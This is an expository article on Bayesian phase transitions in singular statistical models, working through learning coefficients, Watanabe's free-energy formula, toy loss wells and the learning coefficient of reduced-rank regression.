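# Bayesian phase transitions in small singular models: worked examples

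## How a Bayesian posterior trades loss against complexity

A Bayesian phase transition is a shift of most of a posterior's probability from one region of parameter space to another as the sample grows or some other quantity in the problem varies. These shifts occur in singular models, such as mixtures, low-rank matrices and neural networks, in which different parameter values can give the same distribution. When the sample is small, the posterior of such a model tends to concentrate around a simple solution that fits the truth only roughly. As the sample grows, the posterior moves to a more complex solution that fits better. For small models, one can often calculate the sample size at which this happens.

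Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology and others have developed singular learning theory since the late 1990s, using results from algebraic geometry. The theory describes Bayesian inference, but engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which moves the parameters step by step downhill on the error. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats the link between the two as an open problem. Small models are useful because their posteriors can be calculated exactly or simulated at length, so anyone can check the formulas against where the probability is concentrated.

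### Posterior, marginal likelihood, free energy

A statistical model p(x|w) gives a probability to every possible observation x once its parameters w have definite values. The parameters may be the mean of a bell curve or the weights of a network; d counts them. The prior φ(w) is a probability distribution over parameters, which the statistician picks before any data arrive. After n independent observations X₁, …, Xₙ, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters in the light of the data:

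p(w | X₁, …, Xₙ) = φ(w) p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) / Zₙ

The denominator Zₙ makes the total probability one. It also has a meaning of its own, as the prior average of the probability that each parameter gives to the data. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood, and they call its negative logarithm, Fₙ = −log Zₙ, the free energy, after a similar quantity in physics. (All logarithms here are natural.)

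The loss of a parameter measures how badly it predicts. The empirical loss Lₙ(w) is the average of −log p(Xᵢ|w) over the n observations. The population loss L(w) is the expected value of the same quantity under the true distribution, the one that generates the data. In these terms

Zₙ = ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The sample size n multiplies the loss inside an exponential, so if one parameter's loss is 0.01 higher per observation than another's, its relative posterior density shrinks by a factor of e every hundred observations. With a large enough sample, the density of any parameter with a higher loss becomes negligible by comparison. In smaller samples, a region of somewhat worse parameters can still hold most of the posterior if it holds far more of the prior.

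*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) contains a short derivation that makes this exact. At every n,

Fₙ = (posterior average of nLₙ) + KL(posterior ‖ prior)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The first term is the misfit. The second is a charge for narrowing down: if good parameters fill only a sliver of the prior, the posterior must squeeze into that sliver and the divergence grows. Among all distributions over parameters, the posterior is the one that makes the sum smallest.

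### Many parameters, one function

Take the model y = abx + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance one and x has mean square one. Only the product ab affects the predictions, so (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−6, −1) give the same predictions. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a case regular when the population loss has a single minimum and its matrix of second derivatives there is positive definite, so the loss is bowl-shaped nearby, and singular otherwise. The product model is singular for every true slope. If the true slope is 6, the best parameters form the curve ab = 6, and if it is zero, they form the two axes, which cross at the origin.

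When the true slope is zero, the excess loss, L(w) minus its minimum, is a²b² up to a factor of one half. All its second derivatives vanish at the origin, so no quadratic approximation can describe it there. Textbook large-sample statistics relies on such an approximation.

On the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, the near-optimal points, where a²b² is below ε, cover a share of √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) of the area. For ε = 0.0001 that is about 5.6 per cent. The ordinary bowl a² + b² has the same number of parameters, but the points where it is below 0.0001 cover about 0.008 per cent of the area, some seven hundred times less.

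### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient turns this comparison into a number. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters whose excess loss is below ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold, and the integer m is the multiplicity. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1, because the good parameters fill an ellipsoid whose radius shrinks like √ε. The product model with a true slope of zero has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as Levine works out, against λ = 1 for the bowl. A small λ means that good parameters are plentiful.

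In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) interpret the exponent λ as a measure of complexity in bits. Halving an already small tolerance ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so locating a parameter in the smaller set takes about λ more bits.

When the excess loss is a product of powers, we can read λ directly from the exponents. Watanabe (2022) gives the rule in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. If each coordinate u contributes a factor u^(2k) to the excess loss and a factor |u|^h to the prior density, then each coordinate yields the number (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest of these numbers is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. For a²b² with a flat prior, both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For a²b⁴ with the same prior, a gives 1/2 and b gives 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

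Most losses do not come in this form, but a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a change of coordinates can bring any analytic loss into it, patch by patch. Watanabe's 2012 paper gives the example of a small neural network with three parameters, whose excess loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Substituting c = ab(bc′ − 1), with c′ as the new third coordinate, turns the loss into a²b⁴(1 + c′²) and introduces a volume factor |ab²|, which plays the part of the prior. Coordinate a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and coordinate b gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No other patch gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4, half the value of 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

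The local learning coefficient is the same exponent, computed for a small neighbourhood of one solution. In the product model it is 1/2 everywhere on the two axes, with multiplicity two at the crossing and one elsewhere. The global λ is the smallest local coefficient among the best parameters.

λ depends on the prior and the true distribution as well as the model, so the same model can have a different λ when the data come from a different distribution. The usual upper bound, λ ≤ d/2, requires a prior that is smooth and positive. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in regular problems, is zero at the singularities, and according to Watanabe it gives λ ≥ d/2.

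When λ can't be derived algebraically, it can still be estimated by simulation. The tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature. At β = 1/log n, the average of nLₙ over this distribution exceeds the minimum of nLₙ by about λ log n, so dividing the excess by log n gives an estimate of λ. Furman and Lau applied a version of this estimator, restricted to the neighborhood of one solution, to linear networks of up to 100 million parameters and recovered the known theoretical values.

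### Watanabe's formula

The step from volume to free energy is short. Take nLₙ at the best parameter w₀ out of the exponent of Zₙ and ignore sampling noise for a moment. What remains under the integral is exp(−nK(w)), where K is the excess loss. This factor is near one where K is below 1/n and close to zero where K is much larger. The integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), the prior mass within 1/n of the optimum, or c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Minus its logarithm gives the complexity terms of

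Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a random quantity that stays bounded as n grows. Watanabe's theorem is that this survives the sampling noise. It asks for a compact parameter set, a log-likelihood that is analytic in the parameters, and a condition he calls relatively finite variance: the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and any other must be at most a constant times the excess loss. The condition holds automatically if the model can represent the truth exactly, or if the problem is regular. When neither is so, it can fail.

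For a regular model the formula reduces to one that statisticians have used since Gideon Schwarz published it in 1978, the Bayesian information criterion or BIC:

Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

with ŵ the parameter of highest likelihood. The BIC rests on treating the likelihood near its peak as a Gaussian, whose integral over d directions shrinks like n^(−d/2). In a singular model some directions have no Gaussian peak, since the loss is flat along them or rises more slowly than a square, and they cost less than half a log n each. Charging d/2 then makes the model look more expensive than it is.

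Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, use a simulation to show that the BIC can overstate the complexity penalty of a singular model. Their model mixes two Gaussians of variance one and has three free parameters, the two means and the mixing weight. They drew samples of 50 to 100 observations, computed the marginal likelihood by brute-force averaging over the prior, and plotted twice its logarithm, relative to the true distribution, against log n. The slope should be −2λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. With data from a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, the slope was −2.98, close to the BIC's −3. With data from a single Gaussian, which makes one component redundant, the slope was −1.62. The BIC still gives −3 in this case, while the learning coefficient of 3/4 gives −1.5. The samples are small for a large-sample theorem and their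 sizes span only a factor of two, but the singular formula is still close to the simulated slope.

### Phases and the critical sample size

So far one λ describes a whole model. A singular model can also contain several kinds of solution, each with its own loss and its own local learning coefficient, and then the same accounting applies inside the model. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, set this up by covering the parameter space with finitely many regions, the phases. Each region has a free energy of its own, from the integral over that region alone. The marginal likelihood is a sum over regions, so the total free energy is close to the smallest of the regional ones, and the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior mass. For each phase A,

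F(A) ≈ n L(A) + λ(A) log n + c(A)

where L(A) is the loss of the best point in the region, λ(A) is the local learning coefficient there, and c(A) gathers the log log n term, the share of the prior and whatever else stays roughly constant.

The point of lowest loss in a region must lie in the region's interior. If the loss is still falling where the region ends, the lowest point is on the border, and its loss depends on where the border was drawn. Such a region contains no solution of its own, and its free energy depends on the choice of border as much as on the model.

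Now compare a simple phase A with a phase B of lower loss, and write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the value at B minus the value at A. The two free energies are equal when

nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

The n that solves this is the critical sample size. Without the constants the equation becomes

n / log n = −Δλ / ΔL

For n above e, the left side is positive and rises with n. The right side must therefore be positive too, and since ΔL is negative, Δλ must be positive. So a transition to lower loss requires higher complexity. If B had both the lower loss and the lower learning coefficient, its free energy would be lower at every n and no transition would occur. Carroll (2023) points out in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* that every parameter of a regular model has the same complexity, d/2, so only accuracy can separate one from another.

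The rule can fail because of the constants. If B has both the lower loss and the lower λ, but the prior puts very little mass near it, Δc is positive and a crossing can exist.

If B has a loss 0.01 lower than A's and a λ higher by 1, the critical sample size satisfies n / log n = 100, which gives n ≈ 647. A constant gap Δc of 2 would raise it to about 878. (The equation has a second root just above n = 1, where the formula is useless.) The ratio of posterior mass in B to mass in A is exp(F(A) − F(B)), which is one to ten at n ≈ 358 and ten to one at n ≈ 912. The changeover therefore takes several hundred observations. It is abrupt in the sense that mass disappears from A and appears in B without passing through the parameters between them, whereas in a gradual crossover no barrier separates the two solutions.

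The posterior also switches phases later than is best for prediction. Watanabe notes that the expected loss on the next observation equals the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1, which is about L + λ/n for a posterior confined to one phase. In the example, the two phases predict equally well at n = Δλ/|ΔL| = 100, and B predicts better after that. Most of the posterior mass nevertheless stays in A until n is about 647, which is later by a factor of log n.

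When there are more than two phases, it helps to plot each one as a point with λ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis. If we ignore constants, the phase with the most mass at a given n minimises L + λ(log n)/n, and the weight on λ falls towards zero as n grows. Only phases on the lower-left edge of the cloud of points can ever have the most mass. For example, suppose three phases have λ equal to 1, 2 and 3 and losses of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. The middle phase lies above the straight line between its neighbours, so the phase with the most mass changes directly from the first to the third. Chen and colleagues distinguish local transitions, in which two phases swap places anywhere in the ranking, from global ones, in which the top phase changes. They also show that, in a sequence of global transitions, the drop in loss per unit increase in λ must be smaller at each transition than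 at the one before.

### Other ways to move the posterior

Small worked examples usually vary the sample size n, but changing any term of the free energy can cause a transition. Changing the true distribution at fixed n alters the loss of each phase and sometimes its λ, and Carroll produces transitions this way in small two-layer networks. The prior can affect the constant terms or λ itself. In mixture models, statisticians often put a Dirichlet prior on the component weights, with an adjustable exponent that controls how much prior mass lies near a weight of zero. That exponent enters the h of the rule (h + 1)/(2k), and Watanabe reports that moving it past a threshold changes both the learning coefficient and the set of parameters where the posterior concentrates.

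If the likelihood is raised to a power β, the inverse temperature, then nβ replaces n in the volume argument, and the free energy of a phase becomes nβL + λ log(nβ) plus constants. Raising β at fixed n therefore moves the posterior through the same phases as collecting more data would.

### A large-sample formula at moderate n

The theorem describes the limit as n goes to infinity, where the posterior always favors the lowest loss, but transitions happen at finite n. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental tension and say that theory alone may not settle whether the formula is accurate enough in a given range. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the formula to agents that learn from reward. They also drop the bounded remainder, and treat whether this is valid as an empirical question. They add that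 changing the prior can delay or remove a transition.

The neglected terms are not small at these sample sizes. At n = 1,000, log n is 6.9 and log log n is 1.9, so changing the multiplicity by one has as large an effect as changing λ by 0.28. Drton and Plummer knew of no successful approximation to the bounded remainder in any singular model of statistical interest.

The critical-size equation also ignores sampling noise, because it uses the population loss while the posterior depends on the empirical loss. The difference in nLₙ between two phases varies from one dataset to the next by an amount that grows like √n. In the example above, suppose that B matches the truth and A is close to it. The variance of the log-likelihood ratio is then about twice its mean, which gives a standard deviation of roughly 3.6 at n = 647. The equation gives the two phases equal weight at that sample size, but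 a dataset one standard deviation from the average can favour one of them by 36 to 1. The critical sample size therefore describes typical data, and a simulation has to average over many datasets to find it.

The formula with the empirical loss also requires relatively finite variance. This condition holds automatically at a parameter that reproduces the truth, but the simple phase in a transition by definition does not reproduce it. Elliott and colleagues say the condition must be checked case by case at a degenerate minimum that is not the global one. The version of the formula that uses the population loss does not need this check.

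The direct test is to compute the posterior at the n in question, or to sample it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that visit each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior mass. Sampling can also mislead, because a chain that starts in one well may not reach the other in a reasonable time, and its sample proportions then reflect where it started.

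## Losses with one or two parameters

With one or two parameters, the marginal likelihood integral often has a closed form, so we can check the approximate free energy nL + λ log n + c against an exact answer at any sample size. The calculations below use a flat prior and replace the empirical loss with the population loss, so they describe a typical dataset and leave out variation between datasets.

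### Two separate wells

Suppose the loss at each point w on a line is the lower of two curves, (w + 1)² and 0.01 + (w − 1)⁴. The first has its minimum of 0 at w = −1, with λ = 1/2. The second has a slightly higher minimum of 0.01 at w = 1 but is flatter there, with λ = 1/4. The curves meet near w = 0 at a height of about 1, which makes a high barrier between the two minima.

The integral over each well is

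Z(left) = ∫ exp(−n(w + 1)²) dw = √(π/n) ≈ 1.772 n^(−1/2)

Z(right) = e^(−0.01n) ∫ exp(−n(w − 1)⁴) dw ≈ 1.813 n^(−1/4) e^(−0.01n)

The prior density is the same in both and cancels, so the odds in favour of the flat right-hand well are 1.023 n^(1/4) e^(−0.01n).

| n | Odds, flat well to deep well | Posterior share of the flat well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 25 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 62% |
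| 100 | 1.19 | 54% |
| 122 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.52 | 34% |
| 300 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.084 | 8% |
| 500 | 0.033 | 3% |

The two wells have equal posterior probability at n ≈ 122. The approximate rule without constants, n / log n = 0.25/0.01 = 25, gives 120. As the theory predicts, the flat well has more of the posterior at first and the deep well has more later. But the flat well's share never exceeds 64 per cent, and it takes several hundred more observations to fall to nearly zero.

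The close match between 122 and 120 is partly luck, because the constants 1.772 and 1.813 happen to be almost equal. Replacing (w − 1)⁴ with 16(w − 1)⁴ makes the well half as wide but leaves its floor and learning coefficient unchanged. The rule without constants still gives 120, but the exact odds now peak at 0.89, so the flat well never has more posterior mass than the other well and there is no transition.

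The constants can also create a transition that the rule misses. The polynomial (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, which Carroll uses to illustrate competing solutions, is approximately 16(w + 1)² near its left-hand zero and 4(w − 1)⁴ near its right-hand one. If the right-hand well is raised by 0.1, the rule places the transition where n / log n = 2.5. No n above 1 satisfies this, since n / log n is never below e ≈ 2.72 there, so the rule puts the deeper left-hand well ahead at every sample size. Integrating the two wells directly shows that the flatter right-hand well leads until n ≈ 18. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that nobody knows all the lower-order terms, and that they could in principle prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems.

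When two wells have the same minimum loss, the posterior odds between them depend only on λ log n and the constant terms. For example, the wells (w + 1)² and 10,000(w − 1)⁴ both have a minimum of zero. The quartic well is so narrow that the posterior favours the quadratic well at first. The odds on the quartic well are 0.102 n^(1/4), and because of its smaller λ they become even at n ≈ 9,100. The posterior then moves towards lower complexity. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, call this a Type-B transition, and use Type-A for the usual exchange of higher complexity for lower loss. A Type-B transition can be extremely slow. Here the odds grow as the fourth root of n, so moving them from one to ten to ten to one takes a hundred million times as much data.

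### Wells that merge

The loss (w − t)²(w + t)² has two equally deep wells, at t and −t. Near w = t the loss is approximately 4t²(w − t)², a parabola with λ = 1/2. At t = 0 the wells coincide, the loss is w⁴, and λ falls to 1/4.

That is the picture for unlimited data. For finite n, write the loss as (w² − t²)² and measure w in units of n^(−1/4), by setting w = n^(−1/4) u and t = n^(−1/4) τ. Then

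n(w² − t²)² = (u² − τ²)²

and n has disappeared. The shape of the posterior depends only on τ = t n^(1/4). Midway between the wells the density is e^(−τ⁴) times its peak value: 94 per cent for τ = 1/2, 37 per cent for τ = 1, and about one ten-millionth for τ = 2. When t is well below n^(−1/4), the posterior is a single hump, much as if the wells had already merged. With t = 0.1, the two wells begin to separate only at around 10,000 observations.

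The effective learning coefficient, the rate at which the free energy grows with log n, changes over the same range. It equals the posterior average of n times the loss.

| τ = t n^(1/4) | Effective learning coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| large | 0.50 |

A model with a true λ of 1/2 can behave for thousands of observations like one with λ = 1/4 or a little less. Running a sampler at only one sample size is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

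The point w = 0 between the wells is a critical point of the loss, but for t > 0 it is a local maximum. Levine notes that the local learning coefficient is defined only at a local minimum, because where the loss can fall, the volume of nearby parameters with loss at most ε above the point's own does not shrink to zero with ε. One candidate replacement uses the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the point's own. It gives 1/2 at w = 0, the same as in the wells, even though the posterior probability near w = 0 vanishes as n grows. Predicting where the posterior concentrates would therefore require the loss at each point as well as any such coefficient.

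Singular learning theory borrows the names of two kinds of phase transition from physics. In a first-order transition, the lowest free energy moves from one region to a separate one, as it does between the wells at −1 and 1. In a second-order transition, the regions themselves change, with wells merging, appearing or disappearing. Here the wells move together continuously and merge as t goes to zero. If the wells are unequal, as in (w + t)²(w − t)⁴, the merged loss is w⁶ with λ = 1/6, and the posterior behaves as if there were a single well once t is below about n^(−1/6). Carroll's *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* describes a 2021 master's thesis that found both kinds of transition in small neural networks by varying the true distribution, as t does here.

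### Jumps and crossovers in two dimensions

With two parameters, the good solutions can form curves, and the posterior can then move along them without climbing anything. The loss a²b² on the square from −1 to 1 is zero on both axes. Its integral is, apart from terms that vanish exponentially fast in n,

∬ exp(−na²b²) da db = √(π/n) (log n + 1.96)

The factor n^(−1/2) gives λ = 1/2, and the factor log n gives a multiplicity of two. The bowl a² + b² gives π/n, so λ = 1 and the multiplicity is one. If a model contained both as separate regions with equal loss, the region around the crossed axes would hold 37 times as much posterior mass as the bowl at n = 100 and 158 times as much at n = 1,000.

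Raising the loss on the crossed axes by 0.01 gives the bowl the lower loss, so the bowl dominates the posterior once n is large enough. The exact integrals are equal at n ≈ 458. The rule with λ log n alone gives 282, because it leaves out the logarithmic factor that favours the axes. Adding the log log n term, which comes from the multiplicity, gives 492, about seven per cent too high.

To isolate the multiplicity, change the target of the product and consider (ab − s)². For s = 0 the solutions are the two axes. For s > 0 they form a hyperbola with one branch in the quadrant where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. The learning coefficient is 1/2 in both cases, but the multiplicity drops from two to one as soon as s leaves zero. The integral shows how. If a and b are uniform on the square, their product p has density ½ log(1/|p|), so the prior average of the likelihood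 is

Z = ∫ ½ log(1/|p|) exp(−n(p − s)²) dp

Only values of p within about n^(−1/2) of s contribute much to the integral. If s is much larger than n^(−1/2), the logarithm is roughly constant over this range and Z ≈ ½ log(1/s) √(π/n). If s is much smaller, the logarithm grows with n, and Z ≈ ¼(log n + 1.96) √(π/n). The change between the two happens around s = n^(−1/2) and is small. At n = 10,000, the free energies for s = 0 and s = 0.1 differ by 0.89, compared with 4.6 for λ log n. The barrier between the branches, at the origin, has height s², so it also becomes noticeable only when s exceeds n^(−1/2).

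Even with s fixed at zero, the posterior changes as data accumulate. The origin, where the axes cross, has the higher multiplicity, so the posterior mass should eventually concentrate there. The inner square, where a and b both lie between −0.1 and 0.1, covers 1 per cent of the area. It holds 3 per cent of the posterior at n = 100, 18 per cent at 10,000, 42 per cent at a million and 55 per cent at a hundred million. Reaching 90 per cent would take around 10³⁹ observations. The mass moves gradually along the axes towards the origin, at a rate set by log n, and there is no sample size at which the posterior switches.

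This is a crossover because every intermediate parameter along the axes fits as well as the endpoints, so there is no barrier. In contrast, a barrier of height 1 separates the two wells at −1 and 1, and at n = 122 the posterior density at the top of this barrier is about e^(−122) times its peak.

In intermediate cases, whether the two solutions are separate phases depends on n times the height of the barrier. They form a single region of the posterior when this product is far below one and separate phases when it is far above one. For the merging wells, the change happens as nt⁴ passes one. The product also largely determines how easily a Markov chain that moves in small steps gets from one solution to the other.

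### A phase that never leads

A model with three or more phases can skip one of them. Let the simple phase have λ = 0.5 and L = 0.10, the middle phase λ = 1.5 and L = 0.08, and the complex phase λ = 2 and L = 0. Leaving out the constants, the free energies are

- simple: 0.10n + 0.5 log n
- middle: 0.08n + 1.5 log n
- complex: 2 log n

The complex phase overtakes the middle phase at n ≈ 18 and takes the lead from the simple phase at n ≈ 62. At n = 62 the middle phase holds less than 3 per cent of the posterior mass. It overtakes the simple phase only at n ≈ 282, when both are far behind the complex phase. Comparing only the simple and middle phases would therefore suggest a transition at n ≈ 282 that would not be visible in the posterior.

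The middle phase never leads because it lies well above the line through the simple and complex phases in the (λ, L) plane. That line passes through L = 0.033 at λ = 1.5. The phases that do lead lie on a convex curve that descends to the right and flattens out, which is the geometric form of Chen and colleagues' condition for successive transitions. In the toy model of superposition, the 5⁺-gon, a variant of the pentagon, also never leads.

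A phase in convex position has the largest posterior share over some range of n, but not necessarily a majority. If the middle phase had a loss of 0.03, just under the line, it would lead from n ≈ 58 to n ≈ 71, but its share at n = 64 would be only about 39 per cent.

The condition also assumes equal constants, as Chen and colleagues state. Suppose the model contains twenty equivalent copies of the middle solution, for example because of a symmetry, and one copy of each of the others. The copies lower the middle phase's free energy by log 20 ≈ 3. With its original loss of 0.08, the middle phase then has the lowest free energy from the smallest samples until n ≈ 63, and the simple phase never has the lowest. In networks, exchanging hidden units produces many copies of a solution, so positions in the (λ, L) plane alone do not determine which phases will appear.

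### How wide is a jump?

The log-odds in favour of the more complex phase are n|ΔL| − Δλ log n − Δc, where Δc is the difference in constants. One more observation changes them by about |ΔL| − Δλ/n, which is close to |ΔL| when n is large. With a loss gap of 0.01, the odds then grow by a factor of e for about every hundred additional observations.

To move the odds from one to ten to ten to one, the log-odds must rise by 2 log 10 ≈ 4.6. At the critical sample size n_c, if the constants are negligible, n_c|ΔL| = Δλ log n_c. Putting this into the rate of change and dividing the width by n_c gives

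width / n_c ≈ 4.6 / (Δλ (log n_c − 1))

The width of the jump as a fraction of n_c depends on the loss gap only through n_c. With a smaller gap, the jump comes later and spans more observations, but its relative width shrinks only slightly. The sharpness of the jump depends mainly on Δλ, the difference in complexity between the two phases. For Δλ = 1, the width falls to a tenth of n_c only when n_c exceeds 10²⁰, while for Δλ = 10, an n_c of about 270 is enough.

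The formula applies only if the odds reach ten to one in favour of each phase, so the simple phase must first build up a large lead. That lead is greatest at n = Δλ/|ΔL|. In the two-well example, it peaks at n = 25 and is only 1.78 to one. With Δλ = 1/4, probability drifts slowly between two distant places instead of jumping.

### Do phase transitions need an infinite system?

A physicist could object that none of these cases is a phase transition, because the free energy of a finite system is a smooth function of temperature and develops a kink only as the number of particles goes to infinity. This is correct for the two wells, whose exact free energy, −log(Z(left) + Z(right)), is smooth for every n > 0. The kink at n = 122 appears in the smaller of the two separate free energies, an approximation that exceeds the exact value by at most log 2.

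The signals physicists use to find transitions are correspondingly weak. Okada (2015) introduced a Bayesian specific heat to mark crossovers and phase transitions in a regression problem as the sample size or the noise varies. *Intrinsic regularization effect in Bayesian nonlinear regression scaled by observed data* (2020) uses a similar quantity and shows that Bayesian selection changes from a coarse-grained model to a fine-grained one at critical amounts and qualities of data. In physics, the specific heat reflects fluctuations in energy. The closest counterpart in the two-well example is the posterior variance of nL, which equals λ for a single well of this kind. When two wells share the mass, the variance has an extra term equal to the product of their shares times the squared difference between their means of nL.

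Lee and colleagues use the same decomposition for the influence of one training example on another, and point out that the product of shares is largest when the mass is evenly split. But in the two-well example the difference in nL keeps growing with n, so the variance does not peak at the crossing. It peaks at about 1.6 near n = 335, when the flat well has only 13 per cent of the mass left. Using this peak to locate the transition would overestimate n at the crossing by a factor of almost three.

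*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) reports related peaks in mixtures, reduced-rank regression and neural networks. The peaks are in the inverse temperature times the posterior variance of a chosen quantity, and the paper calls their resemblance to physical transitions an analogy. Such a peak is a useful sign that the posterior is divided between configurations, but in a small model it does not have to fall where the leading phase changes.

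The transition becomes sharp in suitable limits, which depend on what varies. If n is fixed and the height C of the right-hand well varies, each unit of C changes the log-odds by n, so the odds pass from 10:1 to 1:10 within a range of 4.6/n. That range is 0.0046 at n = 1,000 and a thousand times narrower at n = 1,000,000. The sample size acts like the number of particles in a physical system, and as it grows, the switch from one favored well to the other approaches a discontinuity at C = 0, even with a single parameter.

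When n varies, more data cannot sharpen the jump, because n_c stays at 122. The number of parameters has to grow instead. If the model has k coordinates, with one well at (−1, …, −1) and the other at (1, …, 1), and the loss in each well is the sum of the k one-dimensional losses, then the odds between the wells are the one-dimensional odds raised to the power k. The crossing therefore remains at 122. With k = 20, the odds favor the flat well by 32 to one at n = 100 and the other well by about 90 to one at n = 150. The variance of nL peaks at slightly over 100, at n ≈ 124. As k goes to infinity, the posterior share of the flat well becomes a step function of n.

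This happens only if the coordinates switch together. If each of the twenty could be in either well independently of the others, the posterior would be a product of twenty one-dimensional posteriors, and each coordinate would shift from right to left as slowly as in the two-well table. Similarly, adding more non-interacting classical particles does not produce a phase transition.

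## Choosing the rank in reduced-rank regression

The wells so far had exponents chosen by hand. Statisticians use reduced-rank regression on real data, and its learning coefficient is known for every size and every true distribution within the model. Such complete results are rare. In *Asymptotics for Model Selection in Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, Drton, McCormack and Windisch (2026) list only two others besides their own: factor analysis and one-dimensional Gaussian mixtures with a fixed variance.

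The model predicts N outputs from M inputs through a narrow middle layer:

y = BAx + noise

Here A is an H × M matrix, B is an N × H matrix, and the noise is independent Gaussian with variance one. The product BA has rank at most H, so the outputs depend on at most H linear combinations of the inputs. A statistician who suspects that two or three combinations of fifteen economic indicators drive ten prices would fit this model and have to choose H.

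Suppose the true matrix C has rank r ≤ H and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square one. The excess loss is then ½‖BA − C‖², half the sum of squared errors in the entries. Replacing (B, A) with (BG, G⁻¹A) leaves the product unchanged for any invertible H × H matrix G. The model has H(M + N) parameters, but the matrices of rank at most H form a set of dimension H(M + N − H).

### The learning coefficient for every size

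Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, derived λ and the multiplicity m for a smooth positive prior on the entries of A and B. Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, restates the result, which comes in these cases:

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| M + H < N + r | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
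| N + H < M + r | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| M + N < H + r | MN/2 | 1 |
| None of these, and M + N + H + r even | [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)²]/8 | 1 |
| None of these, and M + N + H + r odd | The same plus 1/8 | 2 |

Counting directions explains where the cases come from. The true matrix, having rank r, determines r(M + N − r) directions whatever H is. What remains is a smaller problem with M′ = M − r inputs, N′ = N − r outputs and H′ = H − r hidden dimensions, in which the true matrix is zero. The remaining loss is ½‖BA‖², and it vanishes when B sends to zero everything that A produces. If A has rank a, B must vanish on a of the H′ hidden dimensions. Near a typical solution of this sort, the loss rises quadratically in

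c(a) = H′M′ + a(N′ − M′ − H′) + a²

directions and is flat in all the others, so the local learning coefficient of the smaller problem is c(a)/2. The best choice of a gives

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + min c(a)/2

where a runs over the whole numbers from zero to the smaller of H′ and M′. Working out the minimum reproduces every row of the table.

In the first row there are many more outputs than inputs, and the minimum is at a = 0, where the spare part of A is zero and B is free. In the second row there are many more inputs than outputs, so the spare part of B is zero and A is free. When the numbers of inputs and outputs are closer, A occupies about (H′ + M′ − N′)/2 of the spare hidden dimensions and B occupies the rest. If that number is not whole, the two nearest whole numbers tie for the minimum, which produces the extra 1/8 and the multiplicity of two. In the third row the middle layer is so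 wide that λ reaches MN/2, the value for ordinary regression with no rank limit, and adding hidden dimensions does not increase it further.

The count by itself proves only that λ is at most this value, since the coefficient might have been smaller at points where several families of solutions cross. Aoyagi and Watanabe's theorem rules that out. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) uses a similar idea for general models. It gives a formula for the coefficient at many ordinary points of the solution set, which provides an upper bound on λ. For a specific case of reduced-rank regression, the result agrees with Aoyagi and Watanabe's theorem.

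Simulations also agree with the theory. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, estimated λ from the variance of the log-likelihood under the tempered posterior, averaged over 100 simulated datasets. The exact values he compared these estimates with are consistent with a model with six inputs and six outputs. The estimates were within 0.15 of the exact values when the model's rank equalled the true rank. When the model's rank exceeded the true rank, they were 0.08 to 0.35 too low, for values of λ between 8 and 17.

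### Five outputs and three inputs

Drton and Plummer tabulate λ for N = 5 and M = 3. This section lists their values beside half the dimension of each model, which the BIC uses in place of λ.

| Model rank H | Half the dimension | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| 1 | 7/2 | 3/2 | 7/2 | | |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 9/2 | 6 | |
| 3 | 15/2 | 9/2 | 11/2 | 13/2 | 15/2 |

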